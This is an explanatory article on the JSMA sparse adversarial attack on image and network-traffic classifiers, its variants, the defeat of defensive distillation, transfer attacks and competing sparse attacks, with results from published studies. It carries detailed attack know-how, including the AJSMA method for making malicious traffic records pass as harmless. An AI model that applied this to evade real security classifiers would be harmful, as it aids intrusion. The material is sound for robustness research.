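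The researchers computed the average distance for every combination of digits from 1,000 images and showed the results in a grid beside the hardness values. They judged that distance predicted hardness accurately enough, but did not report a correlation coefficient. They also proposed measuring a whole network's robustness by the smallest adversarial distance over a large set of images and targets. A single vulnerable image would determine that minimum, and they noted that an average could replace it.

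The adversarial distance counts useful pairs without weighting them by how useful they are. An image with a few very influential pairs could be easy to attack and still have a distance near 1. The measure also has the problem with logits that Lerma and Lucas identified, so two networks that give identical probabilities can have different adversarial distances.

### A more accurate network

If confidence makes a digit harder to attack, a network that fits its training data more closely should also be harder to attack. The results of Combey and colleagues are consistent with this prediction. They trained a similar LeNet and attacked only the images it had classified correctly, using the JSMA program from CleverHans, a public library of attacks, and keeping θ at +1 and the distortion limit at 14.5%. They then trained another LeNet with accuracy closer to the original and repeated the attack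 on the first 1,000 test images.

| Network | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images | JSMA success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues (2015) | 98.93% | 99.41% | 97.10% |
| Combey and colleagues, main network | 99.98% | 99.49% | 87.34% on test images, 87.68% on training images |
| Combey and colleagues, other network | 99.34% | 98.94% | 96.7% |

On the main network, about one attempt in eight failed, compared with one in 34 in the original experiment. Successful attempts also had to change more pixels, about 44 instead of 32. On the other network, the success rate was 96.7%, close to the original result, so the CleverHans program does not appear to be a weaker version of the attack.

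Combey and colleagues attribute the gap to the better performance of their main network. That network outperforms the original by only 0.08 percentage points on test images, but by more than a full point on training images. The attack may therefore have been harder more because the network fit its training data more closely, which tends to raise confidence, than because it classified new digits more accurately. But the comparison covers only three networks, and the original was also trained with a different procedure.

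Training on adversarial examples also made the attack harder. In a preliminary test, Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 of them to the MNIST training set and trained a new network. In 9,000 further attempts, the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%.

The 97% success rate is for one network from 2015, not for JSMA on handwritten digits in general. The rate can differ by about ten percentage points between two networks with the same design and almost the same test accuracy.

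### Recognisable, but not unnoticeable

An altered digit is an adversarial example only if people still read it as the original digit. To check this, Papernot and colleagues showed original and altered digits to 349 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each image, participants said whether it was a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | Participants | Seen as a digit | Read correctly |
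|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed, θ = +1 | 184 | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels changed, θ = +1 | same 184 | not given | 71% |
| Various values of θ | 203 | 96% | 95% |

(The groups add up to 461 people, so some participants probably took part in more than one experiment.)

People read the altered digits almost as well as the originals when the distortion was within the limit, but misread more than a quarter of them when it was beyond the limit. The 14.29% figure corresponds to the 112 pixels that an attacker can change in 56 iterations, so the study supports the choice of limit. However, two averages can't show at what distortion people's accuracy begins to fall. Accuracy also depended on the size of each change. People did as well as on unaltered digits with θ between −0.7 and +0.7, but read about 90% correctly at −1 and +1.

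Papernot and colleagues concluded that people cannot perceive the changes, but the experiment did not test this. Participants had to name the digit, not say whether the image looked altered, and a person can easily read a 3 while noticing the white specks that cover it.

People would probably notice the changes. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out that when an attacker can change a pixel by any amount, its colour usually differs completely from its surroundings, which makes it "easily visible". The original researchers had also found that the sum of squared differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels was always higher for the adversarial images than for the unaltered ones. A simple program could use this sum to flag altered digits, although they warned that it might not work on other kinds of data.

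In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) compared JSMA with three other attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They judged JSMA's changes the most visible, because it pushes pixels to their maximum value regardless of where they are. A white pixel on a plain black background stands out far more than one in a busy part of a picture.

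To measure this, they divided each pixel's change by the variation in the surrounding three-by-three block and added the results. On MNIST, JSMA scored 80.34 and their own attack scored 44.78, where lower means less visible changes. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they designed their attack to do well on this measure and assessed visibility from example images without testing human viewers. Still, their explanation applies directly to MNIST digits, which are mostly black background.

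Large pixel changes help the attacker because they withstand noise better. Luo and colleagues added random noise to adversarial CIFAR-10 photographs and checked whether the network still gave the target class. At a moderate noise level (a standard deviation of 0.1), 88.5% of the JSMA images still worked, compared with 79.5% for a repeated version of FGSM. At the highest level, the figures were 33.2% and 21.5%. Noise can easily cancel a tiny change to a pixel, but it has less effect on a pixel raised to full brightness.

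A digit can become unrecognisable even when only a few pixels change. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack on human readers instead of networks. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program found a similar image of a different digit, aligned the two, and copied groups of differing pixels into the original. The researchers showed the results to 40 people and counted an attack as successful when at least 70% of the readers chose the same new digit.

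This happened for 55 of the 100 images, and the successful ones had 25.9 changed pixels on average. A typical JSMA image has more, 32, yet people usually still read it as the original digit. Whether a digit stays readable therefore depends on which pixels change as well as how many, but a limit on the L0 distance controls only the number.

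## Variants of the attack

The original JSMA has several known faults, and later variants each repair one or two of them:

| Variant | Fault in the original | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA-F | Logits don't show how likely each class is | Use the softmax probabilities |
| NT-JSMA | The attacker must choose a target class | Lower the correct class instead |
| M-JSMA | The attacker must choose a target and a direction | Consider every class and both directions |
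| AJSMA | One direction for all features; impossible inputs | Choose a direction per feature and follow the rules of the data |
| WJSMA | Unlikely classes count as much as likely ones | Weight each class by its probability |
| TJSMA | Pixels with little room left score too high | Multiply by the room left |

### Probabilities, logits and defensive distillation

The attack has two basic versions, which Carlini and Wagner named after the symbols for the network outputs they use. JSMA-Z, the original attack, uses the logits Z, and JSMA-F uses the probabilities F.

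In Wiyatno and Xu's tests on ordinary networks, the probability version, JSMA-F, needed to change far fewer pixels than JSMA-Z. Carlini and Wagner's results on such networks are more mixed. With a randomly chosen target and no limit on changes, both versions always succeeded. On MNIST, JSMA-F changed 45 pixels on average and JSMA-Z changed 56, but on CIFAR-10, JSMA-F changed 110 and JSMA-Z only 58. When they counted only the easiest target, JSMA-Z still did slightly better on CIFAR-10, changing 20 pixels compared with 25 for JSMA-F.

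The choice matters much more on networks with defensive distillation, a training method that *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* proposed as protection against adversarial examples. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The training has four steps:

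1. Train a first network with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. For a badly written 7, these might be 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities instead of the plain labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

For fixed logits, a higher temperature T shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities. The inventors expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. But Carlini and Wagner found that the logits grow by about a factor of T during training, which offsets the division by T. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100.

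At temperature 1, such large logits produce softmax probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1. If the predicted class's logit exceeds the target's by 6 in an ordinary network, the target has about 0.25% of the predicted class's probability. If distillation increases the difference to 600, the ratio falls to about 10⁻²⁶¹. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so it rounds the target's probability to zero. The derivatives of that probability also become zero, so JSMA-F cannot use them to rank input features.

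Defensive distillation looked very strong at first. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) found that FGSM also succeeded less than 1.5% of the time at temperature 100.

However, the inventors had tested the defence only against the version of JSMA that it disables. The original attack used logits, but they told Carlini and Wagner privately that they had used probabilities against the distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner modified the attack to divide the logits by the distillation temperature before the softmax. On a network distilled at temperature 100, their version reached the target class in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels, so distillation had not made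 the network harder to attack.

Defensive distillation hid the network's derivatives but left it vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that the defence also failed against attacks made on a substitute network, which don't use the distilled network's derivatives. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T did not make FGSM work against the distilled network, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

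Researchers disagree about whether distillation also stops JSMA-Z, whose derivatives do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner reported that it does, arguing that the logit score already gives too much weight to changes in very unlikely classes and that larger logits make this worse. *TEAM* (2020) also found distillation very effective against JSMA and gave a similar explanation.

Wiyatno and Xu found the opposite. Both versions in this table brighten pixels, and the researchers counted only the easiest target for each image:

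| | MNIST | Clothing pictures | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-F success, temperature 100 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| JSMA-Z success, temperature 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pixels changed by JSMA-Z, temperature 1 | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| Pixels changed by JSMA-Z, temperature 100 | 37.1 | 32.5 | 46.8 |

Distillation made JSMA-Z slightly less efficient on CIFAR-10 and more efficient on the other two datasets. The few successful JSMA-F attacks changed only about three or four pixels, so they probably involved images that the network was already close to misclassifying.

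The algebra supports Wiyatno and Xu. If every logit becomes 100 times larger, α and β also become 100 times larger, and their product 10,000 times larger. The signs and the ranking stay the same, so JSMA-Z would pick the same pixels. Larger logits alone therefore cannot explain a failure on distilled networks. A real distilled network is not an exact scaled copy of an ordinary one, so the attack could still behave differently on it. Wiyatno and Xu's test was also lenient, because it set no limit on the number of changes. Even so, their results show that an attacker can defeat distillation with the original JSMA, without knowing the temperature or even that the network is distilled.

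### No fixed target and no fixed direction

NT-JSMA, Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted version, is for an attacker who would accept any wrong class. It takes one run per image, whereas trying every wrong class with JSMA takes nine on MNIST. In its saliency score, α is the derivative of the correct class's output instead of the target class's, and β is the sum of the derivatives for all the other classes. When brightening pixels, the attacker considers only pairs with a negative α and a positive β and ranks them by |α| × β. The attack ends as soon as the network predicts any wrong class.

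Maximal JSMA (M-JSMA) does not require the attacker to choose in advance between brightening and darkening pixels. At each step, the attack scores every pair of pixels for every class and picks the pair and class with the highest score. It then changes both pixels in the direction that raises the class's output if the class is wrong, or lowers it if the class is correct. The attack keeps a record of earlier changes so that it does not alternately brighten and darken the same pixel.

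When M-JSMA uses class probabilities, β = −α, so the score for each pair of input features is α². The attacker therefore picks the pair with the largest absolute derivative for any class.

Wiyatno and Xu compared the attacks on networks trained at temperature 1, which behaved like ordinary ones. All the attacks in this table succeeded on at least 99.9% of images:

| Average pixels changed | MNIST | Clothing pictures | CIFAR-10 |
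|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-F, easiest target | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| NT-JSMA with probabilities | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| M-JSMA with probabilities | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| JSMA-Z, easiest target | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| NT-JSMA with logits | 20.0 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| M-JSMA with logits | 15.3 | 22.0 | 25.7 |

(JSMA and NT-JSMA brighten pixels here.)

When the attack uses probabilities, a single run of NT-JSMA changes only one to three more pixels than the best of nine targeted runs. M-JSMA has a clear advantage only on MNIST. It may sometimes do worse because the class with the largest derivative can change between steps, so its early changes may favor a class that the network never ends up predicting.

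With logits, NT-JSMA changes 20.0 pixels on MNIST, compared with 52.0 for targeted JSMA. In the targeted score, the correct class is only one of the nine classes that make up β, so a pair of pixels can score well without lowering the correct class's logit. NT-JSMA accepts a pair only if it lowers that logit, which is usually the largest and therefore the most important to reduce. However, the classifier is less confident in the resulting wrong answers.

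### Inputs that must follow rules

An image is valid whatever values its pixels take, but many other kinds of data must follow rules. In a record of network traffic, for example, a port number cannot be negative, and some services run only over the TCP protocol. An attack that ignores such rules can produce a record that no real connection could generate.

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues adapted JSMA to this kind of data. Their Adaptive JSMA (AJSMA) accepts a feature if α and β have opposite signs, and uses those signs to decide whether to increase or decrease it. After each choice, a second procedure checks the record against rules learned from the training data. The rules allow a feature to accompany a protocol only if the two appear together in at least one training record.

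Suppose a record uses UDP, and the attacker selects FTP as its new service based on the saliency score. FTP requires TCP, so the procedure switches the protocol to TCP, sets every feature incompatible with TCP to zero, and restricts later choices to compatible features. These extra changes count towards the L0 distance.

In tests on two network traffic datasets, AJSMA made attacks look harmless in more than 95% of attempts. In one run, it changed an average of about four of 123 features. In nearly all the altered records, it set the service to IRC, an old chat system, and increased a count of file accesses. Training records with these two traits were overwhelmingly harmless, and the classifier had learned to rely on the traits.

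The researchers did not check whether the altered traffic would still work as an attack, and a denial-of-service attack may not survive a change of service. They did measure how many features the attacker needs to control, by repeatedly choosing random features for the attacker to leave alone and running AJSMA on the rest. The success rate did not begin to fall until the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 original features, and with five it was still slightly below 50%. An attacker could therefore plausibly leave alone the features that make the traffic work as an attack, although the randomly chosen features may not have been the same ones. The classifiers were also weak on unaltered traffic, with accuracies of about 77% and 75%.

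AJSMA altered the records in such similar ways that the researchers could reuse the changes. They counted how often it changed each feature and applied the most frequent changes, unmodified, to new records. Changing three features was sometimes enough to make the classifier mislabel more than 80% of the test records. An attacker with a list of these changes doesn't need to compute a Jacobian for each input.

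### Weighting by probability and by room to move

Combey and colleagues designed Weighted JSMA (WJSMA) to exclude features that pass the logit score but lower the target's probability. They started from the logarithm of the target's probability, which rises and falls with the probability itself:

log Fₜ = Zₜ − log Σ exp(Zₖ), summed over all classes k

The derivative of the last term is the average of all the logit derivatives, weighted by the classes' probabilities. Separating the target from the other classes gives:

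∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) × ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σ Fₖ × ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ, summed over all classes k except t

The derivative is certain to be positive if the target's logit rises and the weighted sum of the others falls. WJSMA therefore keeps α as before but replaces β with the weighted sum:

β_W = Σ Fₖ × ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ, summed over all classes k except t

The conditions and the product stay the same. Here is a case with four classes, using probabilities from Combey and colleagues and invented derivatives for one feature:

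| Class | Probability | Logit derivative | Probability × derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Target | 0.49 | 1 | |
| Third | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | −10 | 0 |

For plain JSMA, α is 1 and β is 3 + 0 − 10 = −7. Because α is positive and β is negative, the feature meets both conditions and scores 7. But the derivative of log Fₜ is 0.51 × 1 − 1.5 = −0.99, so increasing the feature lowers the target class's probability. WJSMA rejects the feature because β_W is 1.5, which is positive.

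The weighted score can still reject useful features. If the target's logit rises at a rate of 5 and β_W is 0.1, the derivative of log Fₜ is 0.51 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.45, yet the feature fails the second condition. Ranking features by the derivative of log Fₜ would avoid this. JSMA-F in effect already does so, because the derivative of Fₜ is the derivative of log Fₜ multiplied by Fₜ, and Fₜ is the same for every feature. The weighting therefore brings the logit score closer to the probability score.

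WJSMA and plain JSMA also rank features identically when there are only two classes, because the single non-target class has the same weight for every feature. This applies to *ARMOR*, whose classifier only distinguishes real images from fake ones. Plain JSMA is also still used outside image recognition. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), for example, applies it one feature at a time.

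Taylor JSMA (TJSMA) also lowers the scores of pixels that are already bright. It multiplies each derivative by the pixel's maximum value minus its current value, which gives a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the pixel to its maximum. When pixels are scored singly, this factor enters both α and β_W, so a pixel at 0.95 scores 0.05² = 1/400 as much as a black pixel with the same derivatives.

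Combey and colleagues compared the attacks on test images that their networks had classified correctly. They tried every wrong class as a target and allowed at most 56 iterations:

| | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST, average features changed | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10, success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10, average features changed | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

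On MNIST, TJSMA cut the failure rate from 12.7% to 1.3%. Most of the gain came from the probability weights, and the factor for remaining room added less. The averages include only successful attempts, and those for WJSMA and TJSMA include many hard cases in which JSMA failed, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference in averages. Both variants also ran faster than JSMA because they needed fewer iterations.

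Plain JSMA sometimes changes fewer features than the variants, since a greedy search with a better score can still choose a worse sequence of changes. On MNIST images where plain JSMA did better, the variants changed fewer than ten extra features on average, whereas plain JSMA changed more than 17 extra where it did worse.

These targeted tests did not include JSMA-F, so they don't show that the weighting beats switching to probabilities. A later experiment in the same study suggests that the two work about equally well, at least for untargeted attacks. Combey and colleagues ran several versions of NT-JSMA on a small network that recognises traffic signs. With 1% of the features changed, the plain logit version succeeded 65.9% of the time, the weighted logit version 75.4% and the plain probability version 75.3%. With 2% changed, the figures were 81.2%, 89.4% and 88.6%.

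The repairs also work in combination. In a separate test on 1,000 images of traffic signs from 43 classes, with changes to at most 3.7% of the features, the results were:

| Attack | Success rate | Average features changed |
|---|---|---|
| NT-JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 |
| NT-JSMA with weights | 95.31% | 17.63 |
| NT-JSMA with weights and room | 96.87% | 15.86 |
| M-JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 |
| M-JSMA with weights | 99.37% | 15.52 |

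Combey and colleagues did not test M-JSMA with the factor for how much further a pixel can change. That amount depends on whether the attacker brightens or darkens the pixel, so each direction would need its own score.

### Transfer between classifiers

All these variants need the network's derivatives, so an attacker without them has to rely on transfer from a substitute network. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes a way to train one with few queries. The attacker collects a small set of inputs, gets their labels from the target network, and trains a substitute on them. For each input, the attacker uses the substitute's Jacobian to find the direction in which the assigned class's output changes fastest, and shifts the input slightly in that direction to create a new one. The target network labels the new inputs, and the attacker retrains the substitute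 on the enlarged set. Each round doubles the set, so 100 handwritten digits become 6,400 after six rounds.

Combey and colleagues used this method on traffic signs. They didn't stop when the substitute misclassified an image, because the substitute only approximates the target network. Instead, they changed a fixed share of the 3,072 features. The table gives the share of altered images that the target network misclassified:

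| Features changed | NT-JSMA, logits | NT-TJSMA, logits | NT-JSMA, probabilities | NT-TJSMA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 30) | 43.0% | 48.2% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| 3% (about 92) | 65.1% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 5% (about 153) | 71.9% | 77.9% | 76.3% | 77.2% |

With 5% of the features changed, NT-TJSMA with probabilities succeeded on the substitute every time, but more than a fifth of its images failed on the target network. A higher success rate on the substitute did not guarantee better transfer. At the same 5%, M-JSMA with probabilities succeeded on the substitute 100% of the time and transferred 72.3% of the time, while plain NT-JSMA succeeded less often on the substitute (98.5%) but transferred more often (76.3%).

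It is unclear whether JSMA transfers less well than attacks that change every feature. Barni, Kallas and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (2018), using networks that detect whether a photograph has been resized or smoothed. They made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on another with the same design but different training photographs. At its larger step size, an iterative version of FGSM transferred well in three of four pairings. JSMA transferred in only one, at a rate of 78.2%, which fell to zero when the two networks swapped roles. JSMA also failed to transfer between networks of different designs.

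Barni and colleagues suggest that JSMA overfits because it changes only the few pixels to which one network is most sensitive. But the two attacks in their comparison also changed the images by very different amounts. In the pairing where JSMA did transfer, the average change per pixel was 0.07 grey levels for JSMA and 2.53 for FGSM. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* found that the two attacks transfer at similar rates when the total change is comparable. FGSM's advantage in transferring may therefore come partly from its larger changes.

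*Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks* (2023) reports a smaller gap for attacks transferred between two classifiers of network traffic. In one direction, JSMA transferred in 59% to 61% of cases and FGSM in 63% to 77%. In the other, JSMA transferred in 85% to 87% and FGSM in 100%.

Sheatsley and colleagues measured an average transfer rate of 73% for AJSMA between traffic classifiers of the same type, but it transferred much less well on images, which have more features. They suspect the attack stops too early. It ends as soon as an input crosses the first network's boundary between two classes, and with many features a second network may place that boundary elsewhere. The traffic-sign results fit this explanation, since transfer rose steadily as Combey and colleagues changed more features, so an attacker who relies on transfer has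 to give up some sparsity.

### The first-order estimate

Every variant still predicts the effect of a large change from derivatives at the current input. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested the reliability of these predictions by comparing the predicted and actual changes in the margin when one more pixel was set to an extreme colour partway through an attack. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.

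On nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the margin was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five networks for larger photographs, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. Based on the derivatives, changing one of the top 0.1% of candidate pixels in two of those five networks should have reduced the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05. The network was least linear at the pixels with the largest derivatives, so an attacker who always chose the top pixel would often have made the attack worse.

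The study did not test JSMA, and most of its networks were trained to resist attacks, so the predictions may be more accurate on ordinary classifiers. Its findings still suggest two repairs that none of the JSMA variants include. One is to keep a change only if it helps. When the study's own attack accepted every proposed change instead, the share of images still classified correctly was 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points higher. JSMA already runs the network after each change to check the label, so it could also check whether the change raised the target class's score.

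The other fix is to undo earlier changes, as Ruan and colleagues do. On four of the networks for larger photographs, the rank correlation between the derivatives and the actual effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring a changed pixel, but only 0.06 to 0.12 for changing a new one. An attacker could therefore use the same Jacobian to find and reverse changes that contribute little.

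## Computing cost and comparison with other sparse attacks

JSMA changes only a few dozen features, but its search through pairs of features takes far too long on large photographs. Other sparse attacks change fewer features and can handle large images. An early one, from 2016, was slow, but newer ones often need only about a second per image. JSMA is still practical for small inputs, such as records of network traffic.

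### Why the pair search is expensive

An input with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Doubling the number of features therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs that the attacker must score at each step:

| Input | Features | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic record | 123 | 7,503 |
| MNIST digit (28 × 28) | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph (32 × 32 × 3) | 3,072 | 4,717,056 |
| ImageNet photograph (299 × 299 × 3) | 268,203 | about 36 billion |

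For a photograph from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner put the work at 2³⁶ operations per step, or about 69 billion. This is close to n², where n is the number of input features, so it counts each pair twice. Searching larger groups would take even more work because, as Ruan and colleagues note, the number of groups of t features grows as nᵗ. An MNIST digit already has 80 million groups of three.

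The derivatives take little computation by comparison. The score depends only on α and β for each feature, and two backward passes through the network give both. A backward pass computes the derivatives of one number with respect to every feature. The first pass uses the target's logit and gives α. The second uses the sum of all the logits, and subtracting α from its result gives β.

Carlini and Wagner could not run the pair search on ImageNet, so they recorded both the logit version (JSMA-Z) and the probability version (JSMA-F) as failing on all 1,000 photographs. They add that JSMA's success rate drops sharply without the pair search, but give no figures.

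These zeros come from the search procedure, and a better procedure could avoid them. When the attack uses probabilities, the best pair is the two features with the highest α, so the attacker can choose the same features by sorting 268,203 numbers instead of scoring 36 billion pairs.

The logit score also allows an exact shortcut. If feature R raises the target faster than feature P does and lowers the other classes faster, replacing P with R improves any valid pair that contains P but not R. If two or more features are better than P in both respects, P can't be in the best pair, and the attacker can discard it. If the two quantities were unrelated across features, only about 25 of the 268,203 features would remain, or 300 pairs. In a real network they are related, so the number of remaining features could be quite different, but the search would become impractical again only if that number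 were enormous.

### Faster programs

In practice, researchers have mostly sped up the full search. Carlini and Wagner made the JSMA program in the CleverHans library 50 times faster without affecting its results. Even the standard CleverHans program is quick on small images. Combey and colleagues report that it takes about two seconds on a dual-core laptop to turn one MNIST digit into each of the nine other classes.

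Attacking many images at once saves more time. Combey and colleagues used a graphics processor to run targeted attacks on the first 1,000 MNIST test images. Attacking the images one at a time took 3,964 seconds with JSMA and 2,797 with its Taylor variant. Attacking all 1,000 in one batch took about 250 seconds with every version. The Taylor variant lost its advantage because a batch finishes only when its slowest image does.

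An attacker can also skip the pair search and change one feature per step. Combey and colleagues describe this version of their weighted attack but report that pairs gave better results, even though each step takes more computation. They made that comparison using derivatives of the logits, and pairs have no advantage when the attack uses derivatives of the probabilities instead.

### The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack

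JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them two at a time. The L0 attack by Carlini and Wagner instead starts with a set of modifiable pixels that includes the whole image, and removes pixels from that set one after another.

The L0 distance itself gives an optimiser nothing to follow, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a pixel changes at all and then stays there. Carlini and Wagner therefore solve a smoother problem, based on the L2 distance, inside each round:

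minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(highest other logit − target's logit, 0)

Here δ is the list of changes and ‖δ‖² is the sum of their squares. The function f is positive while another class leads and falls to zero when the target catches up. The constant c sets how much weight the optimiser gives to reaching the target. It starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds. Each round has four steps:

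1. Solve this problem, changing only the pixels that are still allowed to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply the size of its change by the derivative of f at the altered image. The result estimates how much the change contributes to reaching the target.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Start the next round from the current solution, which is usually close to the new one.

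The attack ends when the optimiser can no longer reach the target, and the last successful image is the result.

Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and has a derivative of size 0.1, while another has changed by 0.1 and has a derivative of size 2. Their contributions are 0.05 and 0.2, so the attack freezes the first pixel, even though it changed five times as much. Carlini and Wagner also tried the simpler rule of freezing the pixel that changed least, but the final images then had about 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

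This procedure avoids two weaknesses of JSMA. In every round, the optimiser readjusts all the remaining pixels jointly and can give them intermediate values. The attacker also judges each pixel by its contribution to a finished adversarial example, whereas JSMA uses a derivative at an image that the network still classifies correctly. The search is still greedy, because a frozen pixel is never unfrozen.

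With a random target class, the L0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST, compared with 45 for the better JSMA version, and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 58. The gap was wider for the hardest target class, with 33 pixels versus 100 on MNIST and 24 versus 150 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the L0 attack always succeeded and changed an average of 410 pixels for a random target, less than half a percent of the image.

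### What the extra computing time buys

Combey and colleagues compared the L0 attack with their own variants on CIFAR-10, counting each colour value as a feature:

| | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA | Carlini-Wagner L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 94.99% | 96.96% | 99.89% |
| Average features changed | 38.82 | 37.45 | 24.97 |
| Images attacked | 8,381 | 8,381 | 100 |
| Time for nine targets | about 100 seconds | about 100 seconds | about 90 minutes |

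The L0 attack changed a third fewer features than Taylor JSMA but took at least 54 times as long. When Combey and colleagues processed images in batches, their own attacks took 25 seconds, so the L0 attack took more than 200 times as long.

The L0 figures are less certain than the others because the attack was too slow to run on more than 100 images. The average for each JSMA variant excludes the hard cases on which that variant failed, whereas the L0 attack almost always succeeded. The L0 attack's advantage in sparsity would therefore probably be somewhat larger if the attacks were compared on the same cases.

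A test on traffic signs is fairer because every attack used the same 1,000 images. Any wrong class counted as a success:

| Attack | Success rate | Average features changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor JSMA, non-targeted | 96.87% | 15.86 | 11 minutes |
| Maximal JSMA with weights | 99.37% | 15.52 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 97.81% | 13.56 | 72 hours |

Here, the L0 attack changed only about two fewer features per image than Taylor JSMA but took roughly 400 times as long, which makes it a poor choice for testing a classifier on thousands of small images.

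The slowdown depends heavily on how the attacks are implemented. Carlini and Wagner found that their L0 attack was only 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA. They warned that exact timings can mislead because some attacks ran in parallel and others did not.

### Changing a single pixel

A more extreme approach fixes the number of pixels to change in advance, sometimes at one, and searches for the best position and colour. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019) does this with evolutionary search, which needs no derivatives. Each candidate lists five numbers per pixel, two for position and three for colour. The program keeps a population of candidates, combines them into new ones, and favours those that most reduce the network's confidence in the correct class.

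The search method differential evolution made a standard network misclassify 24% of 100 CIFAR-10 test images by changing one pixel, 70% by changing three and 79% by changing ten. Another search method did worse with one pixel (12%) but better with ten (85%). A one-pixel search has to set five numbers and a ten-pixel search 50, so part of the difference at higher pixel counts may come from how well each method handles larger searches.

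Changing one pixel is therefore sometimes enough, but usually not. The attacker also can't choose which wrong answer the classifier gives in this version, and changing one pixel can change three features.

### σ-zero: a smooth count of changed features

Newer attacks use derivatives but avoid both JSMA's pair search and the many rounds of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the L0 distance with a smooth approximation:

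L0 ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 1 counts as 0.999, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, a change of 0.01 as 0.09, and no change as 0. The total is close to the number of clearly changed features, but it varies gradually, so an optimiser can reduce it by following derivatives.

The attack adds this count, divided by the number of features, to a penalty that applies while the network still gives the correct answer. It then takes 1,000 steps, each of which moves the whole image in the direction that reduces the total and resets to zero every change smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises a little whenever the network is wrong, which removes more changes, and falls whenever the network is right, which lets changes back in. The attack keeps the sparsest adversarial example it has found.

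Cinà and colleagues found that without the reset, the optimiser changes every feature by a small amount, so the attack is no longer sparse. The reset also lets the attack undo earlier changes.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, σ-zero changed a median of 11 of the 3,072 features and took 0.73 seconds per image. The closest rival in sparsity changed 16 and took 4.68 seconds. The time gap was much larger on ImageNet. On an ordinary network there, σ-zero changed a median of five features in 1.18 seconds, while the rival changed seven in 232 seconds. These attacks are untargeted, so the counts aren't comparable with the targeted Carlini-Wagner results.

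### Sparse-PGD: separating where from how much

σ-zero looks for the smallest number of changes. Other attacks accept a fixed limit, such as 20 pixels, and try to succeed within it. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps like those of FGSM and moves the result back within the limit after each one.

Ordinary PGD tends to get stuck on its first choice of pixels when the number of pixels it can change is limited. Sparse-PGD therefore keeps two lists, one with a colour change for every pixel and one with a continuous score for every pixel. It changes only the pixels with the highest scores, say the top 20. The attack uses derivatives to update both lists at each step, so a pixel outside the top 20 can build up its score over several steps and then replace a lower-scoring one. If the chosen pixels stay the same for three steps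 in a row without success, the attack draws new random scores.

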